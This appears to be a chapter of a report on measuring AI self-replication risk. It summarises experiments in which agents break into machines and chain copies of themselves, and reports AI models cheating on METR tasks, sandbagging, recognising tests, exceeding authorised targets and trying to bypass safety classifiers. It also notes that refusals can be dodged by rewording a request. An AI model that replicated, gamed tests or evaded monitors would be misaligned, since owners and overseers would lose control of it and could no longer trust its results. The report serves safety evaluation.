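| Attempts allowed at each step | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 8% |
| 2 | 84% | 42% |
| 3 | 94% | 72% |

An agent that recovers well from mistakes can complete a long sequence even if it is only moderately good at each step, which is one reason Kinniment and colleagues included the ability to recognise a failed strategy and adopt another in their definition. Many copies would help too. If ten copies each made one independent attempt at the full sequence with an 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 55%.

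An average score also hides differences between the steps. If the success rates were 90%, 90%, 60%, 30% and 30%, the average would still be 60%, but the chance of completing all five steps would fall to about 4%. If the agent could never complete one of them, the chance would be zero. The institute found that models were weaker at the later stages, so the scores for each area are more useful than the average.

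On the other hand, an agent may not need to pass every task. If there are two ways to get money and each works 60% of the time, an agent that can try both has an 84% chance of getting it. Multiplying the scores of tasks that are alternatives would make replication look harder than it is.

### When one step affects the next

Multiplying the separate scores is only correct if the steps are independent. The general formula is:

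P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given success at step 1) × P(step 3, given success at steps 1 and 2) × …

Separate tests measure how well an agent does from a starting point that the evaluators have prepared. In a real attempt, the agent would start each later step from whatever its earlier steps had left behind, so these tests don't measure how likely it would be to complete that step.

The true chance of completing the whole sequence can be higher than the product of the scores on each step, because many of the steps need the same skills, such as reading error messages and checking whether a command has worked. For example, an agent might check its work in 60% of its runs, succeeding at every step when it does and failing at every step when it doesn't. It would then score 60% on each separate test and also complete the whole sequence 60% of the time.

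The true chance can also be lower, because a mistake at one step can affect later ones. In the 2023 email task, the agent researched the wrong person, which spoiled the message it then wrote. A separate test of the writing step would have supplied correct research. An agent might also spend all its money on a powerful server and be unable to keep it running, or attract attention at one stage and lose its access at the next. If success at one step always ruined another, the agent would never complete the sequence, even if it scored 60% on every separate test, so five scores of 60% are compatible with any chance from 0% to 60% for the whole.

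The trials by Air and colleagues provide a real example of a loss between steps. In one set of runs, an agent had to break into another computer and then start a second agent to install a copy there. The researchers had split the work because a single agent would have filled its context window. Leaving out the runs in which the model refused, the first agent gained full control of the other computer 64% of the time. In only about 40% of those cases did the second agent find the model's files, and in about three-quarters of the cases where it found them, a working copy resulted:

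0.64 × 0.40 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19

The success rate fell most when one agent handed over to the other. Finding files sounds easier than breaking into a computer, and searching a machine for a password was one of the easiest tasks in the 2023 suite. Testing this step separately would probably have given a higher success rate, and evaluators who used that rate would have overestimated success on the whole process.

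These difficulties help explain why researchers disagree about what the replication evidence means. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They counted RepliBench as weak evidence against autonomous replication because the models fell short on some of the component tasks. They counted a study by Xudong Pan and colleagues as weak evidence for autonomous replication because models copied themselves in a more integrated test. Because these results conflicted, they rated the ability "speculative".

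The two studies may be compatible. Pan and colleagues gave the agent direct access to the machine where the copy was to run, while RepliBench also covers getting money and computing power and keeping access to a machine afterwards. A model could be good at copying itself to a machine it can already access and bad at these other tasks. Uuk and colleagues describe the studies as complementary and point out that neither shows a model replicating without help through a realistic series of obstacles. They suspect that researchers may never be able to responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions.

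## Experiments on the complete replication sequence

Researchers have also had agents carry out replication from start to finish under controlled conditions. These experiments show whether an agent can join the steps together, which tests of separate steps cannot establish.

In every experiment, the researchers did part of the work for the agent. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave the agent access to the machine where the copy would run. Palisade Research required its agent to break into the target machine, but made the break-in easy. Anthropic tested whether agents could spread across small, unprotected devices. None of the experiments required an agent to earn money or pay for a computer.

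### Copies on a machine the agent could already use

The Fudan group's first study, published in December 2024, tested two open models with roughly 70 billion weights each, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. A scaffold let each model run commands, and the researchers told the model to make a separate, working copy of itself. In ten trials per model, Llama succeeded 50% of the time and Qwen 90%, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 24% to 76% for Llama and 60% to 98% for Qwen.

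*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025) extended the test to 32 systems, again with ten trials each. Eleven of them succeeded at least once. The agents received the goal but no procedure. In most cases, an agent first checked what software and files it ran on, then wrote a plan. To replicate, the agent had to log in to the target machine, install any missing software, transfer its weights and scaffold, and start both.

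A trial counted as a success only if the copied model and scaffold ran on the target and answered requests without depending on the original. The team therefore mainly tested open models, since a copied scaffold for a closed model would still depend on the developer's server.

The agents often had to deal with problems they hadn't been told about. Some shut down other programs that were in the way. Some agents still succeeded in additional tests where the team left software off the target machine, restricted its network connection or gave it too little disk space.

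Larger models tended to do better, with success rates of 10% for a model with 14 billion weights and 70% for one with 123 billion. Air and colleagues note that a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights also reached 70% in this study, so size can't be the whole explanation. General ability may be a better predictor, since only models that averaged more than 39 on LiveBench, a benchmark of general skills, made a working copy.

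### The dispute over the "red line"

The Fudan group called its first paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. Several international statements on AI safety use "red line" for the few things that AI systems should never be able or allowed to do, commonly including self-replication. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models between April 2024 and February 2025 and concluded that they were still far from self-replication. The models the Fudan group tested ranked well below some of those models on public leaderboards, so the two sets of results looked contradictory.

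Pan and colleagues suspected that the scaffolds were part of the reason. Their scaffold prompted the model to write down what it still lacked and to plan three steps ahead. The companies had not published enough about their own scaffolds for a proper comparison.

The tasks also differed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had mostly tested separate skills, some of them harder than anything in the Fudan sequence. The Fudan definition only requires an agent to copy itself to "a target device which it has access to". In the first stage, which the team called "resource acquisition", the agent logged in and installed software, whereas other evaluators use the term for obtaining money or computers. A weak model could therefore complete the Fudan sequence while a stronger one failed the companies' tests.

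Another objection, in BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, was that the models had copied themselves because the researchers told them to and gave them the tools. This is a good reply to anyone who took the study as evidence of AI systems going rogue, but it does not affect the finding about capability, since an agent that can replicate when told to has the skills it would need to do so without instructions.

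Whether the models crossed a red line depends on how the line is defined. By early 2025, some open models had copied themselves to another computer on request, which crosses the line if copying on request is enough. That is a modest ability, since an engineer could write a short program to copy the same files and start the same model, but it was new for agents to work out the procedure themselves. The Fudan studies did not test whether an AI system could get hold of a computer its owner has not offered and keep a copy running there, which a stricter definition would require.

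### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested part of that ability. Their agent started on one machine and had to break into another, find the login details needed to control it, copy the weights and scaffold across, and get the copied model to answer requests. Each target had one deliberate weakness of a common type and no extra defences. The agent received a single prompt, which gave the target's address but no instructions on how to get in.

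The table shows the results on the first target.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
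| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The published success rates exclude refusals, which makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. It succeeded in 33% of the remaining runs, which is the better estimate of its ability, and in 15% of all runs, which better reflects what happened when the researchers simply asked. But the refusals were inconsistent, and the Qwen models' refusals could be avoided by describing the same task differently. Anyone with an open model's weights can also train it further so that it no longer tends to refuse. Refusals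 therefore give little protection against a person who wants a model to replicate.

The researchers gave the Claude and GPT models the files of Qwen3.5-122B to install instead of their own weights, which stay on the developers' computers. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore means that it usually left behind a working Qwen model, which is much worse at the task. Ten attempts by Opus 4.6 would produce about eight copies of Qwen. If each copy then made one attempt, at Qwen's measured success rate of 19%, they would add only one or two more.

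Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate how well open models might do once they catch up. The results also suggest what Opus 4.6 could do if somebody leaked its weights, although a model larger than Qwen would need more hardware on each machine it copied itself to.

The comparison between open and closed models is also rough because the closed models worked as a single agent, while the open ones had to hand the second half of the job to another agent. There were also few runs, so although GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both scored 33%, the true rate for either could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%.

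The improvement between generations is much clearer. The gap between Opus 4's 6% and Opus 4.6's 81% is far too large for chance to explain, and Anthropic released the two models only nine months apart. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considered this trend the new part of the study.

Almost all of the improvement came in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but copied the weights onto it in only eight and got a working model in two. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time and copied the weights in 32 of 37 runs. It then started the model's server in 26, but the model answered requests in only six. GPT-5 logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs and never produced a working copy. Opus 4.6 was better at moving very large files and getting a model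 to run on an unfamiliar machine, tasks that have a good deal in common with machine-learning engineering.

### From one copy to the next

An agent that makes one copy starts a spreading population only if the copy can also replicate. Air and colleagues tested this by saving the machine's state after a successful run and using it as the starting point for an attack on a different target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, again without refusals.

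The later targets had different weaknesses, but they do not seem to have been harder to break into. The agent gained full control of the first target in 64% of runs, and of the later ones in about 95%. However, among the runs that gained control, the share that produced a working copy fell from 30% on the first target to 9% on the second and 7% on the third. One possible explanation is that the copies had to work from a less orderly installation than the one the researchers had prepared for the original. If so, a success rate measured on the first copy overstates how well later generations would do.

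In those runs, the researchers' software started each new attack. The researchers also tried a version in which the agent had to launch the next attack itself, from the copy it had just made. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 of these runs, or 6%, and Qwen3.6-35B did so in 1 of 16.

The longest chain ran outside the laboratory network. The team rented four machines from cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B in Canada. The agent broke into the American machine, copied itself there and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy to the Indian one. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each, without human help. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

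This shows that a chain is possible, but not how often an agent would complete one. If each hop had a 33% chance of success, as on the first target, and the hops were independent, only about 4% of attempts would get through all three. The agents also didn't have to search for targets, because the researchers had set up every machine so that a fixed name led to the next one.

### Soft targets and noisy transfers

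Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, thought this was probably the first time a model had exploited weaknesses to copy itself to a new server. He was not very alarmed, because malicious software has copied itself between computers for decades. He compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks to The Guardian, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, and expected much less frightening results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

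Air and colleagues largely accept this. Their targets had no intrusion detection and no limit on repeated attempts. Each one also kept its login details where an agent could reach them after getting in, which real web applications rarely do. They reply that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in, and that other research shows models getting better at breaking in. OpenAI's agents did get into a real company's systems when they attacked Hugging Face in July. But the Palisade tests made breaking in so easy that the better models almost never failed at it. The 81% is therefore best read as the success rate of an agent that has already found a way in.

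O'Reilly's other objection was about file size. He said that sending about 100 GB through a company's network for every new copy would make far too much noise for a skilled attacker. Qwen3.5-122B's files total about 119 GB, which take about 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. That is long enough to trigger an automatic alarm but too short for most security teams to respond.

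Air and colleagues agree that defenders could in principle notice such a transfer and unusual activity on the GPUs, but argue that this may be hard in practice. The agents transferred the files by different methods and set up each copy differently, so there was no fixed pattern to look for. Companies that work with AI also routinely move large models. This matters because a machine with GPUs good enough to run the copy probably belongs to such a company.

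Their argument from speed is weaker. Making a new copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. That median covers all kinds of intrusions, including many by people who tried to stay hidden, so it may not apply to an attacker that moves a hundred gigabytes at a time.

The researchers expect a different obstacle to be the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. An agent outside the laboratory would have to find machines that it can reach and break into and that have suitable GPUs. Only a small fraction of internet servers have such GPUs.

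*Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes an academic proof of concept that used stolen computing power to run an open model and spread further. Its designers supplied it with custom tools.

### Small models on household devices

An agent that could run on ordinary devices would have many more possible targets. Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied this possibility for cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, which often have poor security. Anthropic published their study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, on 12 October 2026.

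The researchers divided replication into five stages: the agent finds a device, gains the ability to run programs on it, transfers the weights, gets the model running there, and repeats the process from the new device. They tested some of these stages separately.

To test whether such devices can run a useful model, the researchers bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory, so they spread Google's Gemma 4 26B across all 15, with two layers on each. People, not an agent, did the installation, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). The model ran but produced only 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 100,000-token job takes about three days.

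Another test covered the installation stage. An agent using Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, had to get a similarly small model running on nine types of hardware, and succeeded on eight. Several of these, such as server processors and a Google chip built for AI, are more common in data centres than in homes. The Czech article *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (Centrum.cz) adds that the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation could read notes left by the one before. The weights did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the notes.

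Zhou and Freeman simplified the task considerably to test the complete sequence, using eight simulated Android devices that each had an entry point requiring no password. GLM-5.2, a large open model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. Its 744 billion weights take up more than a terabyte, and it ran on a separate server throughout, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, on each device. Shutting down the server would have stopped the spread, because the installed models could not have continued it by themselves.

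In the experiments, the models that can complete the whole sequence are too large for the devices. Models small enough to fit can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic stressed that it had not shown an autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), Zhou and Freeman regard the test with open entry points as an upper limit on what would happen in reality. Assuming an open entry point may be fairly realistic for the cheapest devices. Researchers who studied Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, found that some TV boxes ship with this entry point open. Standard versions of Android protect it in several ways.

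Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* shortened this to a forecast that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by then. The original forecast refers only to the level a model needs in the simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman think small models that spread with their own weights may become possible soon after that.

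The forecast's date had not yet arrived in November, when La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical. The clearest confirmation would be a model with at most 30 billion weights completing the sequence on the eight simulated devices without help. Even that would not address the problem of running on real devices at a fraction of a token per second.

A population of this kind would also have little computing power. If someone took over a network the size of Kimwolf and ran one copy of a model on each group of 15 devices, there would be about 133,000 copies. Anthropic estimates that their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 H100 GPUs. The copies would be hard to remove because no central machine would control them, but they could do little research on improving AI.

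### How many attempts a copy needs

A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone shuts it down. Suppose that a copy makes n attempts in its lifetime and that each succeeds with probability p. Then:

average number of new copies = n × p

The population grows if n × p is greater than 1, so a copy needs more than 1/p attempts. In the runs where Qwen3.5-122B had to continue the chain itself, p was about 6%. At that rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts to replace itself, even without any defences. The table also shows how long these attempts would take if a copy made them one after another and each lasted 30 to 60 minutes, as successful attempts did.

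| Success per attempt | Attempts needed to replace itself | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B, continuing the chain itself) | 16.7 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B, first target) | 5.3 | 2.6 to 5.3 hours |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B, first target) | 3.0 | 1.5 to 3 hours |

Copies could therefore persist despite a low success rate if they survived long enough. A copy that went unnoticed for ten days would have time for at least 240 attempts. However, every attempt needs a suitable target, and the success rates in the table come from machines that the researchers had made vulnerable. If only one in a hundred machines that an agent tried were suitable and as vulnerable as those in the experiments, the overall success rate would fall from 6% to 0.06%, and a copy would need about 1,700 attempts on average to replicate once. Most of these attempts would be short, since an agent can often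 tell within seconds that a machine is unsuitable.

Defenders can prevent growth without catching every copy. If they shut down a fraction d of new copies before these make any attempts, the average becomes:

average number of new copies = n × p × (1 − d)

If they catch half of the copies this early (d = 0.5), the number of attempts needed to produce one surviving copy at a 6% success rate doubles to about 33.

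Chance strongly affects whether a population survives its early stages. A copy that makes 17 attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, has a 35% chance of failing every time. With 34 attempts, each copy produces about two others on average, but a population that starts from a single copy would still die out about 18% of the time. If ten copies started independently, the chance that all their lines died out would be negligible. A person who deliberately launched many copies would therefore be much more likely to start a lasting population than a single agent that escaped.

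The same calculation gives slower replication on household devices. Centrum.cz reports that the smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to get a copy running. If this were the only stage that could fail, and it succeeded 45% of the time, a copy would need about 2.2 attempts on average to replace itself, which would take two and a half to five days. At 84%, the best success rate with notes from earlier generations, it would take one and a half to two and a half days. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect such a population to take days to double.

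That leaves time for a response, and some evidence comes from Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked devices. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections were gone after 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notification. A copy that survived two weeks would have time for at least six attempts, so providers would have to cut off most infected devices within the first few days to stop the population from growing.

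## What can make a score too low or too high

The success rates in these experiments are evidence about risk only to the extent that they reflect what the agents can do. A score may be too low because the evaluators did not get the agent's best performance, or because the agent held back. It may be too high because the agent cheated, or because the tasks were easier than real work. When a developer uses a score to argue that a model is safe, a score that is too low is the more dangerous error, while one that is too high can cause a false alarm.

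### How hard the evaluators tried

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra training and computing power. When they put in little effort, a low score partly reflects their weak set-up. After the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold for cybersecurity tasks, the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the institute's best scaffold, a model needed about 13% as many tokens to reach a success rate of 25%. Whether a token budget is large enough can therefore depend on the scaffold.

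The institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot fine-tune them, does not give them as much computing power as they could use, and does not always build a special scaffold. Somebody with a strong interest in the result might do all three. But extra effort doesn't always raise scores much. According to a comment in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR tried the coding tools Codex and Claude Code in place of its own scaffolds and found no significant difference. Evaluators therefore can't correct for weak elicitation by adding a fixed margin to every score.

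Refusals lower scores too, as they did for GPT-5.4 in Palisade Research's replication test. Evaluators can exclude the refused runs, which leaves them with less data, or ask the developer for a version of the model that does not refuse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided both the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual refusals.

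### What zero successes can rule out

GPT-5 never made a working copy in the 47 Palisade runs in which it did not refuse. Suppose that each run is independent and has a chance p of success. The chance of 47 failures in a row is then (1 − p)^47. To find an upper limit for p at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^47 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/47) ≈ 0.062

Zero successes in 47 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. At any higher rate, 47 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper limit when there are more than a few dozen runs.

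| Runs without a success | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 47 | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent with a success rate of 6.2% would have a 95% chance of at least one success in its next 47 attempts. If an agent can retry a task repeatedly, 47 failures are weak evidence of safety. The same arithmetic applies to tests of reliability. METR (2026) estimated in January that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length to measure how long a task an AI system can complete 99% of the time.

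The upper limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. More failed runs with the same scaffold and target would lower it, but they wouldn't rule out that the model might succeed half the time with a better scaffold. The logs are more helpful here than the count of successes because they show how far each run got. GPT-5 nearly always logged in to the target, so a better scaffold might only have needed to fix the last part of the job. An agent that got stuck at the first step every time would have the same upper limit but would be much further from success.

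### Underperforming on purpose

The calculation assumes that the agent was trying to do well. Evaluators call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The AI Security Institute reports that models can do this when instructed to, and that they can lower their performance on dangerous tasks while doing as well as usual on harmless ones. In the institute's own tests, even open models several generations behind the leading ones could underperform subtly.

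To check whether models underperform on purpose without being told to, the institute ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. It found a few cases where models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently, but none where a model reasoned about underperforming on purpose. If the transcripts were independent, zero cases in 2,700 would put the rate of such reasoning below about 0.11%.

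That limit covers only the sandbagging that the monitor would have caught. The monitor reads a model's outputs and its chain of thought (its written reasoning). Monitors of this type become less accurate as tasks get harder, probably in part because a deliberate mistake on a hard task looks much like an honest one. The institute also tried probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They worked well on small models but lost accuracy when a larger model did a complex task with tools.

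In July 2026, Anthropic reported that monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company had found no sandbagging. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag without detection in tests where researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI has not shown that Astra sandbags without being pushed to, but a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence against sandbagging for Astra than for earlier models.

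### What a time horizon measures

Cheating can make a score too high, and METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large the effect can be. The test measured the model's time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself usually works much faster.

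METR gives a model tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

The formula also shows why time horizons become unreliable for the best models. With b = 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed at about 74% of four-hour tasks, one with a horizon of 71 hours at 95%, and one with a horizon of 270 hours at 99%. Once a model passes nearly everything in the test, a few more successes or failures can change its estimated horizon severalfold.

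The estimates were already imprecise before Sol. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa, writing for METR, said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and those for older models by less.

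### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts it as cheating when a model gets a better result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
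|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

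Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate Sol, which might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting it as a success gives Sol credit for work it did not do. Finding a fault in a test environment does take skill, and that skill could help an agent escape from a real one, but these tasks were meant to measure something else. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

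METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of what Sol could do. Even the lowest figure could be too high, because METR would have counted any undetected cheating as success. METR also believes the amount of cheating depends partly on the wording of the prompts and task instructions, so another evaluator might have found a different rate.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI progress. This conclusion is reasonable, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, and an independent test should be able to detect one. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

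METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because a company that notices and reports cheating would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the cheating rate is therefore ambiguous unless evaluators know how the developer achieved it.

Giving a model more room to reason, which evaluators do to avoid underestimating it, may also make it cheat more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited loopholes slightly more often when they put more effort into reasoning, although the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

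### Tasks tidier than real work

A score can also be too high even when the agent follows every rule. Leaked answers can raise it, as can the kind of contamination that the MLE-bench team tested for. Without these problems, an agent may still do well on a benchmark but produce work that nobody would use.

In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents fix problems in real software projects and automated tests check the fixes. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that the projects' maintainers would not have accepted about half of the fixes that passed. METR does not treat this as a fixed limit on the agents, since more elicitation or human feedback might improve their work. But reading the pass rate as the share of usable fixes would overestimate that share by a factor of about two.

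Time horizons have the same weakness. METR's tasks are well defined, and an agent can do them without knowing much about an existing codebase or working with anyone else. Time horizons also depend on the type of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software and research tasks.

A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs. METR notes that some tasks are only worth handing over to AI if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the curve above with b = 1, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon would reach 98% only on tasks that take a person about 14 minutes. This estimate is rough because the curve is less reliable at such high success rates. The required rate also depends on how much harm a failure would do, and an agent that makes subtle mistakes in a company's training code can set researchers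 back by weeks.

### When a model recognises a test

Models can often tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

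They then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a random transcript from a test gets a higher score than a random one from real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest.

Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest. This comparison does not isolate progress over time, because the Claude series starts with a small model, Haiku 4.5, and ends with a much larger one, Opus. Asking a model about a transcript may also make it think of a possibility it would not otherwise have considered, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what these models would notice unprompted. Models released since the study may do better.

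A model that knows a task is a test still has to solve it, so this knowledge need not spoil a measurement of capability. It is a bigger problem for alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave. In a November 2026 study summarised in METR's notes, Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell them apart. The models often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave. Such a model could behave well where evaluators look for misbehaviour and differently elsewhere.

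Evaluators often look for evaluation awareness by checking whether a model writes that it might be in a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more often than earlier models. But a model may recognise a test without writing about it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview showed signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

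Researchers disagree about how much such suspicions affect behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes evidence on both sides. In one study, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, but in another, the same kind of change had at most a small effect on open-weight models' answers. Anthropic also tried suppressing such reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering the model's internal activity, and in some cases this made it more likely to misbehave in honeypots. The effect may therefore depend on the model and on what the test lets it do.

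Uncertainty about whether a model recognises a test weakens good results. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's product safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Astra may respect limits much better than Sol, or it may be better at recognising this sort of test. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning to the model's system card that the absence of failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider this result together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

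Bad results also become harder to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that it is in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences. It might be more careful with a real company's computers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

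### Corrections and their limits

Some of these errors are easier to correct than others. Evaluators can improve elicitation with time and money, and they can publish results under several assumptions, as METR did for Sol. They can also read transcripts for signs of cheating or sandbagging. METR's *Featured Research* describes MALT, a dataset METR has published of such behaviour, both instructed and uninstructed. Other researchers can use it to check what their monitors miss, at least for known kinds of misbehaviour.

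Researchers can reduce the effect of evaluation awareness if they have access to a model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. After they adjusted its internal activity, the model behaved during the test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but the researchers had created the hidden behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for. Outside evaluators also rarely get such access to closed models.

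Evaluators can also make tests more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute gave three Anthropic models opportunities to sabotage research and found no sabotage. But it warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that sabotaged research only when confident of success.

Developers can also monitor models in real use, where there is no test to recognise. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found attempts to bypass safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At a rate of 0.01%, evaluators would have to examine about 30,000 independent responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Monitoring can find behaviour this rare because it covers so many responses, but by then the model is already in use on real systems.

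## How developers turn scores into safety thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said its models need stronger safeguards. If a new model falls short of the threshold, the developer can go ahead with its existing safeguards. This decision usually rests on an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe in some respect because tests show it can't do what the harm requires.

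### The five premises

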